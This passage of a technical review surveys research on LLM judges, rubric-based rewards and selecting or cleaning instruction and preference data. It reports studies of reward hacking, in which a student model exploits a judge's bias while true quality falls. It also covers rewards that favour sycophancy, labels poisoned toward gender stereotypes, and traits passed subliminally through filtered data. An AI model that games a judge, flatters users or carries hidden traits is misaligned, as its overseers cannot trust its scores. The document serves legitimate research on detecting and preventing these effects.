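Individual principles were also ambiguous. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 81% of the time, so differences between models explain only a minor part of the disagreement.

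Clearer wording can make judges agree more without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges from three companies apply rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings. On the summaries, this raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to about 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect.

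However, the judges' agreement with human experts did not improve, as the correlation changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Rewriting a disputed clause can lead the judges to interpret it the same way, but people may not share that interpretation.

Developers can also train a judge to follow rubrics. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *FairJudge*, and also trained the judge to be less affected by the order and length of responses. Together, these steps raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human labels from 69.6% to 76.8% on one test. Without the rubric-training stage, agreement reached 74.1%.

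### When the labels contradict the constitution

One way to settle how criteria combine is to give each one an explicit weight. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into a rubric of 329 items, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

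Three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each generated responses, scored them on every item and ranked them using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then found the initial weights by fitting them to each model's rankings, rather than setting them by hand.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, which here means changing an assessment to match the user's opinion. Yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, so the reward would have encouraged it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The positive weight may arise because the judge ranks whole responses, so agreement with the user can sway it even when the prompt includes the rule against sycophancy. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference unnoticed, because it has no separate weight for sycophancy to inspect.

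One of the two ways Gaebler and colleagues corrected the reward was a sign constraint, which limits desirable behaviours to weights of zero or more and undesirable ones to weights of zero or less. The rankings still determine the size of each weight within those limits. If the unconstrained weight on sycophancy were +0.2, for example, the constrained fit would probably set it to zero. That would remove the direct reward for sycophancy, but the weight on a related item such as warmth might still reflect some of the preference for it.

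The other correction adds a penalty on sycophancy. To test it, the researchers asked each model to rate the same text twice, once after the user praised it and once after the user criticised it. Stronger penalties narrowed the difference between the ratings in all three models, including on types of text that were not in the training data. Some difference remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic response the lower sycophancy score. The results were similar when the researchers started from the sign-constrained weights.

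A rubric can also block a bias that its items cannot express. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Students trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and also made more stereotyped film recommendations, while students trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so the stereotype was hard to learn from the labels.

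These experiments optimized the reward only mildly, because the researchers fine-tuned the student on the highest-scoring response from a fixed set. In reinforcement learning, the student keeps generating new responses and can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

### What happens when a student trains against the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

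J = r + B + ε

where r is the true quality of the response, B the judge's bias and ε random error. The student exploits the reward when training raises B while r stalls or falls. The judge's score rises whether r or B grows, so a developer who watches only that score cannot tell exploitation from improvement.

Wang and colleagues added a known bias to a judge by giving a fixed bonus to responses with a certain surface feature, and kept the score without the bonus as a stand-in for true quality. In six of eight experiments, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the worst case, training with the added bias lowered the student's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without it raised the score to 47.4. Exploitation of the bias tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature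 already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones, presumably because ordinary learning made the feature more common.

Averaging several judges, like the majority vote described earlier, reduces ε but not a bias they all share. A third paper titled *Judging the Judges*, by Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), tested such combinations in training. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without alignment training, separately with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. Scores on HealthBench ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training, so the choice of judge alone made a large difference. Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.307, between their separate results of 0.296 and 0.338.

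Two changes made the combination more useful. The first gives a judge less weight when its rating is uncertain. Each judge rates a response from 1 to 5, and the researchers use its probabilities for the five ratings to calculate an average and a variance. The weight is

c = 1/(1 + variance)

If one judge assigns 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a rating of 5, its average is 4.1 and its weight is 0.92. If another is split evenly between 2 and 4, its average is 3 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is 3.7, which is slightly closer to the confident judge's average than the plain average of 3.55 is.

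The second change removes a response from training when the judges' ratings of it differ by more than a fixed fraction of the scale. The researchers replace its reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so it has no effect on the student.

| Judges | Method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | one rating | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain average | 0.307 |
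| Gemini and DeepSeek | average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Dropping disagreements made the larger difference for Gemini and DeepSeek, although it removed only about 5% of responses. The result depends heavily on the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, that pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped and 0.330 at the chosen threshold of 30% of the scale, but 0.301 at 25% and 0.273 at 35%. The researchers chose the threshold on prompts from the same benchmark they used for the final scores, which probably inflated the method's scores. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they chose the threshold on separate questions. The best combination there scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was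 not statistically significant.

Judges may share a bias toward long answers. In a separate check, the student's responses grew longer with all four judges examined, from an average of 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742. For GPT-4o-mini, adding a length penalty cut the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815 while the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Much of the extra text was therefore unnecessary. If two judges both overrate long answers, they would agree on them, and the filter would keep them. The filter could also discard a response because one judge noticed a danger that the other missed.

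## How is good data selected from an existing dataset?

Written principles change what a teacher or judge produces, but many developers start with a finished dataset, often made by someone else, and have to decide which examples to keep. In most selection methods, the developer scores and ranks every example, keeps those above a cut-off, trains a student on them and compares it with a student trained on the full set.

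This comparison alone doesn't show that the score works. If 5,000 examples are enough to teach a model what a good answer looks like, almost any 5,000 will match the full 50,000. A fair test therefore also requires training a model on a random subset of the same size.

### Ratings from a judge

The 2023 Alpaca dataset contains 52,002 examples with responses by text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples (18%) that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA models on them.

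GPT-4 compared the students' responses in both orders. On all four test sets, it ranked the student trained on the selected examples above the students trained on all of Alpaca and on 9,000 random examples. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter students on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the student trained on selected data won on 63 prompts, the student trained on all of Alpaca won on 33, and the two tied on 64.

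Benchmarks with fixed answers show smaller differences. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter students.

| Benchmark | 9,000 random examples | 9,229 selected examples | All 52,002 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 |

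The selected examples beat the random ones on every benchmark, although the differences on DROP and HumanEval were tiny. On MMLU, the full dataset was better than either subset.

Lowering the cut-off to 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples, and a student trained on them was about as good as one trained on the full dataset. Chen and colleagues also trained students on random subsets of the 9,229 selected examples. A student trained on about 6,000 of them matched one trained on the full dataset, and a student trained on all 9,229 did better, so the amount of data still mattered after filtering.

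The filter removed examples unevenly across subjects. It kept only 85 of 718 programming examples (12%), and the student trained on the filtered data was no better at coding than the one trained on all of Alpaca.

### Classifiers that learn the ratings

Having a strong model rate every example is affordable for 52,000 examples but expensive for millions. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the report on Microsoft's phi-1 model, describes a cheaper method. The developers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 of their more than 35 million files and samples of Python code, or 0.3%, for their educational value to someone learning basic programming.

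A smaller code model then turned each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned to predict GPT-4's rating from the embedding. The forest could then rate the remaining files without further calls to GPT-4.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a similar rating for web pages. Llama 3 gives a page one point if it has some basic educational information, and more points for qualities such as clear writing and suitability for a school curriculum, up to a total of five.

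Both filters select raw text for a model's initial training, but a developer can use the same method on instruction data as long as the rating fits the purpose. A high rating for educational value doesn't ensure correctness, for example, because a program can illustrate a concept clearly and still contain a bug.

### Instruction-Following Difficulty

Other methods calculate the score from the student's own probabilities, without a stronger model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), which measures how much the instruction helps the student predict the response:

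IFD = L(response | instruction) / L(response)

Here L is the student's loss per token, meaning −log p averaged over the response, where p is the probability the student gives to each token. The numerator uses the loss with the instruction in the prompt, and the denominator uses the loss without it.

The table shows invented probabilities for the response "Rivers carry salt", alone and after each of three instructions. The example treats each word as one token.

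| | No instruction | "Why is the sea salty?" | "Tell me something about nature." | "Name a fruit." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rivers" | 1% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| "carry" | 30% | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| "salt" | 10% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Average loss | 2.70 | 0.84 | 2.36 | 3.38 |
| IFD | | 0.31 | 0.87 | 1.25 |

The method discards examples with an IFD above 1, because the instruction makes the response harder to predict and the two probably don't belong together. It keeps the highest-scoring examples from the rest, on the assumption that the student can already follow instructions with low scores.

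In this example, the method would discard the fruit question and prefer the vague request about nature to the specific question about the sea. An instruction can score high because it is difficult or because it gives little information about what the response should be. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the response is true.

A model with no alignment training may not follow instructions well enough to give useful scores. Li and colleagues therefore first trained it for one pass on 1,000 varied examples, ten from each of 100 clusters of similar instructions. They then used it to score the examples in Alpaca and in WizardLM, a dataset of about 70,000 more complex instructions, and trained LLaMA 7B on the highest-scoring ones. The AlpacaEval scores in the table are the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the student to text-davinci-003.

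| Training data | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 26.5 | 41.7 |
| 5% of Alpaca, highest IFD | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| All of WizardLM | 62.0 | 37.8 |
| 10% of WizardLM, highest IFD | 61.4 | 33.1 |

Selection clearly improved the judge's verdict on the Alpaca student but made little difference for the WizardLM student. Human raters agreed with the judge. On 100 prompts, they preferred the student trained on selected Alpaca data by 49 to 26, but the one trained on selected WizardLM data by only 37 to 31. Selection lowered MMLU scores by about five points for both students.

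The IFD score was related to how useful the Alpaca examples were for training. Students trained on a random 5%, 10% or 15% of the examples all did worse than the student trained on the full dataset, and students trained on the examples with the lowest IFD did worst of all.

### Testing examples as demonstrations

A model can often do a task better when its prompt includes one solved example, which is called a one-shot demonstration. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models*, used this as a cheap substitute for training on each example separately. Their method, Nuggets, measures how well the model predicts the correct answers to a fixed set of m tasks, first without a demonstration and then with the candidate example z in the prompt. The score is

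G(z) = (number of tasks on which z raises the average log-probability of the correct answer) / m

An example's score is the fraction of 1,000 tasks drawn from Alpaca on which it helps, so an example that helps on 830 of them scores 0.83. A tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. The table shows the results for LLaMA 7B.

| Examples used | Number | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Length of student's responses |
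|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52,002 | 25.4% | 4.83 | 396 |
| Score up to 0.5 | 9,542 | 11.0% | 4.41 | 241 |
| Score above 0.5 | 42,460 | 26.1% | 4.86 | 413 |
| Score above 0.8 | 7,525 | 32.5% | 5.34 | 519 |
| Score above 0.85 | 619 | 28.2% | 4.87 | 617 |

Training on the 619 highest-scoring examples, about 1% of Alpaca, matched or beat training on the full dataset. The students' responses also grew longer as the cut-off rose, and judges often favour longer responses. Length may therefore explain part of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because the student with the longest responses was not the best.

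Nuggets is expensive. Scoring 52,002 examples on 1,000 tasks takes 52 million evaluations, compared with two per example for IFD.

A method from 2025 also uses demonstrations but selects for nearly the opposite property. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, find the most similar other example in the dataset for each candidate. They then calculate the Model Instruction Weakness Value:

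MIWV = L(response | instruction, similar example) − L(response | instruction)

If the loss is 1.4 without the similar example and 1.6 with it, the value is +0.2. The method keeps the examples with the highest values. Jiang and colleagues argue that a similar example should help, so if it doesn't help, the model lacks an ability it could learn from the candidate. The value can also be high because the dataset contains nothing similar, which makes the selection more varied. A wrong response could also get a high value, since seeing a correct answer to a similar question would make the wrong one less likely.

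LLaMA 2 7B scored 39.5 on AlpacaEval after training on 520 Alpaca examples, compared with 27.8 after training on all of Alpaca. Its average on four benchmarks with fixed answers rose only from 55.3 to 56.2. Selecting 1% of WizardLM raised the AlpacaEval score from 59.3 to 60.1.

Nuggets keeps examples that are good demonstrations for other tasks, while MIWV keeps examples for which a similar demonstration does not help. With either method, a model trained on the selected 1% of Alpaca can match or beat one trained on all of it. This suggests that beating a model trained on all of Alpaca is easy, and is weak evidence for any particular theory of what makes an example valuable.

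### Rewriting weak examples

A filter that rejects a bad response also discards its prompt, even if the prompt was good. Reflection-Tuning, another method from 2023, instead has a stronger model criticise an example and write a better instruction and response. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes related methods, including LIFT, which revises instructions automatically, and CoachLM, which makes complex instructions less ambiguous.

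Revision could have kept the 633 programming examples that the AlpaGasus filter removed. It takes more compute than scoring, because the model has to write a full response instead of a number. It also replaces the original teacher's mistakes with the rewriting model's, so it is closer to generating new data than to selecting existing data. Constitutional AI's revision step works similarly but starts from responses that the teacher has just written.

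### Cleaning preference pairs

A developer who suspects that a preference pair is mislabeled can remove the pair or swap the winner and loser. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. For each version of the data, they trained Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses and then on the pairs with DPO. They scored the results with a reward model that had not been used for cleaning.

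One method had GPT-4o score both responses in a pair and flagged the pair if the rejected response scored higher. Another trained eight reward models on the dataset itself and flagged the pairs with the smallest average gap between the chosen and rejected responses. A third used six public reward models and flagged a pair when all six, or a majority, scored the rejected response higher. Other methods used the complexity or variety of the prompts, or instruction-following difficulty (IFD). The table gives the average reward for the main methods.

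| Method | Action | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o | swap | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest reward gap | remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Smallest reward gap | swap | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models | remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
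| All six reward models | swap | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority of reward models | remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of reward models | swap | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Complex prompts only | remove | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| IFD of the chosen response | remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |

Cleaning often did harm. Of the 52 results from 13 methods on four datasets, only 22 were better than no cleaning. Removing pairs by majority vote was the only method that helped on every dataset.

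Swapping labels was especially risky. It improved the reward in only three of 20 cases, while removing pairs improved it in 19 of 32. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Such prompts tend to produce two weak responses, so reversing the label doesn't help. PLC-DPO treats tied pairs separately for a similar reason. Swapping also makes a correct label wrong whenever the detector makes a mistake, while removal only loses the pair.

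When both responses in a pair are harmful, a single judge still has to prefer one of them, and it keeps the pair about half the time. Six models are more likely to disagree, and Yeh and Li found that voting removed more of these pairs than a single judge did.

Majority removal also worked with other training methods, improving the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset. Across five different students, the benefit depended more on the dataset. Removal helped every student on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it helped in only five of the ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The evidence is therefore weaker for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a model.

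Some of the results are hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models flagged halved the reward, but removing every pair that a majority flagged, which includes all of those pairs, gave the best result. Unstable training may be responsible. The scoring model may also share preferences with the reward models that voted, which would favour the voting methods. The main comparison doesn't include a student trained after random removal, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from training on fewer pairs.

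Yeh and Li also report a "win-tie rate", the share of prompts on which GPT-4o rated the student trained on cleaned data at least as highly as the other student. This rate can exceed 50% even when the student trained on cleaned data loses more often than it wins. For example, 30% wins, 30% ties and 40% losses give a win-tie rate of 60%.

### Does selection beat a random draw?

The early experiments on instruction data used small datasets from a single source. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selection methods on two much larger datasets. OpenHermes 2.5 has about a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat has about 440,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Each method selected 10,000 examples, and the researchers also drew five random samples of 10,000.

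The table shows average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The fifth column gives results for a simple rule the researchers added, which groups similar examples and selects the longest from each group.

| Student and dataset | Five random draws | IFD | Best of the six methods | Longest examples | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 | 55.1 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
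| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 | 48.7 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, WildChat | 58.5–59.6 | 57.4 | 60.5 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 52.8–54.4 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 54.6 |

None of the six methods was significantly better than random selection. A test based on five random draws and a handful of benchmarks would miss small improvements, but the best method never scored more than a point above the best random draw, and IFD scored below all five draws in three of the four cases. Choosing long examples helped Llama and made little difference to Qwen.

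Xia and colleagues tested only methods that don't need a stronger model, because they considered judge ratings too expensive at this scale, so their result doesn't directly contradict AlpaGasus. They also left out Nuggets, which would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 large graphics processors.

IFD failed partly because short texts tend to have high losses per token, and the instructions it selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens. Another problem was that the highest-scoring examples were similar to each other. One of the six methods kept the examples with the highest loss. Taking the top examples from each of many clusters, instead of from the whole dataset, raised this method's average from 54.0 to 57.2 for Qwen and from 47.6 to 52.5 for Llama.

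A more successful method starts from the tasks the student is meant to do. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million to train Llama 2 7B. Its method, RDS+, needs a small set of sample questions and answers for each task. It runs each sample and each candidate through the model, averages the model's internal representations of each text, and measures how similar each candidate's average is to each sample's. It then cycles through the tasks, each time adding the candidate most similar to one of that task's samples.

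| Selection method | AlpacaEval | SQuAD (reading) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 43.2 | 87.9 | 47.5 |
| IFD | 57.4 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| Mixture chosen by people (Tülu 2) | 54.4 | 86.9 | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 45.6 | 89.0 | 50.9 |

With 6% of the data, RDS+ came within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool. IFD had the highest AlpacaEval score of these four, so a developer who tested only with AlpacaEval would have chosen it, but it did so badly on reading that its average was nearly 12 points below random selection.

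The advantage of RDS+ depends on good samples. In a second experiment with a newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 76.1 with samples from the target tasks, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. With samples from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, it scored only 67.3. Finding similar examples also takes computing time, and Ivison and colleagues calculate that, for the same total compute, RDS+ clearly beats random selection only when the developer selects roughly 326,000 examples or more.

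### Training settings can change the winner

Inconsistent training settings are another reason for caution. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, collected ten studies that had trained Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 examples. The number of passes through the data ranged from 3 to 15, the learning rate varied fivefold and the batch size sixteenfold. Few of the studies justified their choices.

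One study compared LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples chosen by hand, with the 1,000 Alpaca examples that had the longest responses, under 16 combinations of settings. At least five combinations favoured the Alpaca examples and at least two favoured LIMA, so a researcher could have reported either set as better, depending on the settings used.

The best settings used 15 passes, but seven of the ten studies had used three. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 128, three passes give the student about 24 updates, and 15 passes give about 120. Many published comparisons may therefore measure how quickly a dataset starts to help rather than how good a student it can produce. The ranking of datasets is not completely arbitrary, however. Under the best settings they tried, Moon and colleagues found the long Alpaca responses arguably better, as the original study had.

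### A comparison at equal token budgets

Comparing equal numbers of examples can favour long ones, because they contain more text to learn from. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, therefore compared groups with equal numbers of tokens. They scored examples on total length, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, the rarity of the words in the response, and the response ratio:

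response ratio = tokens in the response / tokens in the prompt

For each measure, they sorted the examples and split them into three groups with about the same total number of tokens. They trained Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each group, using two large collections of language tasks, Natural Instructions and FLAN. They judged success mainly by the student's loss on unseen examples.

The response ratio was the most reliable predictor. Similarity in meaning looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the group with middling similarity did best. That group held 49% of the examples with a high response ratio. After the researchers removed those examples and regrouped the rest, the middle group lost its advantage. Removing the examples with high similarity barely changed the results for response ratio.

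One likely reason is that the student learns mainly from predicting the response, so a long prompt uses up the token budget without teaching it much. In FLAN, examples with a high ratio had a median of 44 prompt tokens and 24.5 response tokens, while the rest had medians of 113.5 and 3. At these sizes, responses make up 36% of the tokens in high-ratio examples and 3% in the others, so a high-ratio selection contains about 14 times as many response tokens for the same budget. The ratio may therefore measure the amount of training signal more than its quality.

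The ratio also depends on the type of task. In examples with a low ratio, the student often has to give only a single word, such as "positive" for a review, while in those with a high ratio it has to write the review. An example's answer can be wrong whether its ratio is low or high.

The evidence is limited to one run per condition and the early part of training. Claude Sonnet 5 also graded the students' answers, but its scores for the different groups overlapped heavily. The experiment had no randomly selected group, so it ranks the measures but doesn't show that any of them works better than random selection.

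### How the results fit together

The early gains and the later failures can both be real, because the experiments differ in several ways that affect the outcome.

Alpaca had more bad examples to remove. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of good examples and 30% of bad ones. If 40% of a dataset is bad, filtering lowers that share to 18%. If only 5% is bad, the share falls to less than 2%, so the student has little to gain. A further experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with this. They applied their filter to a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, and a student trained on the roughly one quarter of examples that were kept was comparable to, but not clearly better than, one trained on all of them.

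Variety matters more in a large mixed dataset. Alpaca's examples come from one teacher and have a similar form, so their scores are comparable. In a pool of mathematics, code and conversation, the score also depends partly on the type of task, so keeping only the highest-scoring examples can remove most examples of some types. A random draw keeps roughly the original proportions.

The measured gains also depend on the test. The largest early gains appeared when judges compared chat responses, while Xia and colleagues mostly used benchmarks with fixed answers. IFD shows the difference most clearly. On Alpaca, it raised AlpacaEval scores and lowered MMLU scores, and it did the same on a larger scale in the experiment with 5.8 million examples. It seems to select data that makes a student model's answers more appealing to a judge at the expense of other abilities.

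AlpaGasus and IFD both beat random subsets of Alpaca, so missing comparisons with random selection are not the main reason the same scores failed to work on other datasets. RDS+ did better at scale because it uses examples of the tasks the student model will have to do, which the other scores do not.

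## What can quality filtering not remove?

Even a score that beats a random draw is only an estimate of quality, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring examples also keeps many that the rater overrated. Suppose a rating is the true quality of an example plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve. On average,

quality above average = (rating above average) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q is the variance of quality and V_e the variance of the error. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half, so examples rated 2 points above average are on average only 1 point better. The other point is error in their favour.

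Filtering by a noisy rating still improves the data. If quality and rating error both have a standard deviation of 1, the top 10% of examples by rating are 1.24 points better than average, compared with 1.75 if the rater were perfect. But their ratings are also 1.24 points too high on average. If the errors are random, they only let in some bad examples. If they come from a bias toward long answers, the filter selects for length as strongly as for quality, and the student model learns to write long answers.

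Averaging several ratings reduces only the part of the error that varies between them. With four independent ratings, an average 2 points above the mean would correspond to 1.6 points of quality. If half the error variance is the same in every rating, that average would correspond to 1.2 points, and adding more ratings would not raise this above 1.3. The second case is more realistic. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats a judge's repeated ratings as correlated, and adds that a trustworthy sample for checking them is often costly to obtain.

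### Correcting the rater's errors

A developer can estimate a rater's error rate without knowing any true scores, by comparing the ratings of similar examples. Pang and colleagues (2025) do this in their DS² method, which *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) describes and builds on. DS² represents the errors with a score transition matrix T, where T_ij is the probability that an example whose true score is i receives the rating j. For a perfect rater, T has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

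The method assumes that examples with similar embeddings have the same true quality, and that the rater's errors on them are independent. Suppose a rater labels examples as good or bad and is right 80% of the time on each kind. Two similar examples then get the same rating with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so a developer who observes 68% agreement can infer that the rater is 80% accurate.

The neighbours' ratings can then correct individual scores. Suppose half of all examples are good, and one rated good has two close neighbours rated bad. If all three are actually good, these ratings have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. If all three are bad, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. The example therefore has a 20% chance of being good. *LM-mixup* (2025) uses a similar calculation on a scale from 0 to 5 and trains a model with the corrected scores as rewards.

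The correction assumes that examples with similar embeddings deserve similar scores. Two solutions to the same equation can have nearly the same embedding even though only one is right, and the method would then pull their scores together. The correction also applies the same error rates to every example with a given true score, so its matrix can represent a rater that often gives a 4 to work that deserves a 3, but not one that does so only for long answers. If a rater overrates two long answers with similar embeddings, the method treats their matching scores as evidence of accuracy.

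### Errors that the score does not measure

A filter can also fail because its score has nothing to do with the error. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, showed this by adding known errors to preference pairs. They trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They then produced wrong labels in three ways:

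- Random noise flips each label with a fixed probability.
- Stochastic noise flips labels more often when the two responses have similar scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- Gaussian noise adds a bell-curve error to each response's score and picks the higher result.

They trained a small model from Google's T5 family with DPO on summaries and dialogue, and measured how often its responses scored higher than those of the model before DPO. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At equal error rates, the three kinds of noise did similar harm.

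The filter kept only pairs in which the reward model was confident that one response was better. A confidence threshold of 80% removed more than half the data but consistently improved the student under stochastic and Gaussian noise. It did not help against random noise, and the share of wrong labels stayed the same at every threshold. A threshold of 99% left so little data that the student performed worse under all three kinds of noise.

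The result for random noise depends on how Gao and colleagues defined confidence. Their lowest threshold, 50%, removed nothing, so the measure must be the confidence in whichever response scores higher, regardless of the label. A pair with a score gap of 2 gets 88% confidence whether or not its label was flipped. The filter therefore removes close pairs, which stochastic and Gaussian noise mostly affect.

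A filter that compares each label with a second opinion can remove most random flips. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and an independent check is right 85% of the time. If we keep only the pairs where the label and the check agree, 71% of the data remains, and about 4% of those labels are wrong. But if the check shares the original judge's biases, it will confirm many of the wrong labels.

In one respect, Gao and colleagues tested the filter under ideal conditions, because the filter's reward model also defined the correct labels. Yeh and Li's comparison included a similar filter, tested on real datasets. It removed the pairs with the smallest reward gaps and had mixed results.

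### What a strict cut-off removes

A strict filter turns small differences in average score between kinds of example into large relative differences in how many survive. Suppose programming examples score 0.3 standard deviations lower than the rest, and the scores otherwise follow the same bell curve. A cut-off that keeps 50% of the other examples keeps 38% of the programming ones, one that keeps 18% keeps 11%, and one that keeps 1% keeps only 0.4%. The 18% and 11% are close to the proportions in AlpaGasus, which kept the responses that ChatGPT rated highly.

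Liu, Tao and colleagues (*CoachLM*, 2023) blame this loss for AlpaGasus's relatively weak answers to coding instructions, and argue for revising poor examples instead of discarding them. Seventeen language experts at Huawei examined about 6,000 examples from Alpaca and found faults in 46.8%, including vague instructions, irrelevant responses and tasks that a language model could not do. The work took 129 person-days, and checking the whole dataset at that rate would take more than 1,100.

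Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, CoachLM, on the experts' rewrites so that it could improve weak examples. They then ran it over the rest of Alpaca, which raised the share of high-quality examples from 17.7% to 78.9%. A student trained on the revised data followed instructions 29.9% better on average across four test sets. Without CoachLM, putting the experts' own revisions back into Alpaca raised the student's win rates by 8.4% on average.

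The 17.7% matches the share that AlpaGasus kept, so the figures for high quality probably come from the same kind of ChatGPT rating. If so, part of the rise may reflect features that ChatGPT rates highly, such as the explanations that CoachLM often adds to short responses. However, revision keeps the programming examples, whereas a strict filter keeps them only if it has a separate cut-off for each kind of task.

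### Traits that do not show in the text

All the filters so far depend on a fault that a person or model could recognise in the example. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a case with no such fault, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed every output that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

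Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary prose can carry a preference too. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. One judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a second judge later rejected only about 2% of the rest, so a quality filter should keep such examples. When the teacher had been told to love dolphins, a student trained on its paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 4 points for three other animals, with no clear effect for owls.

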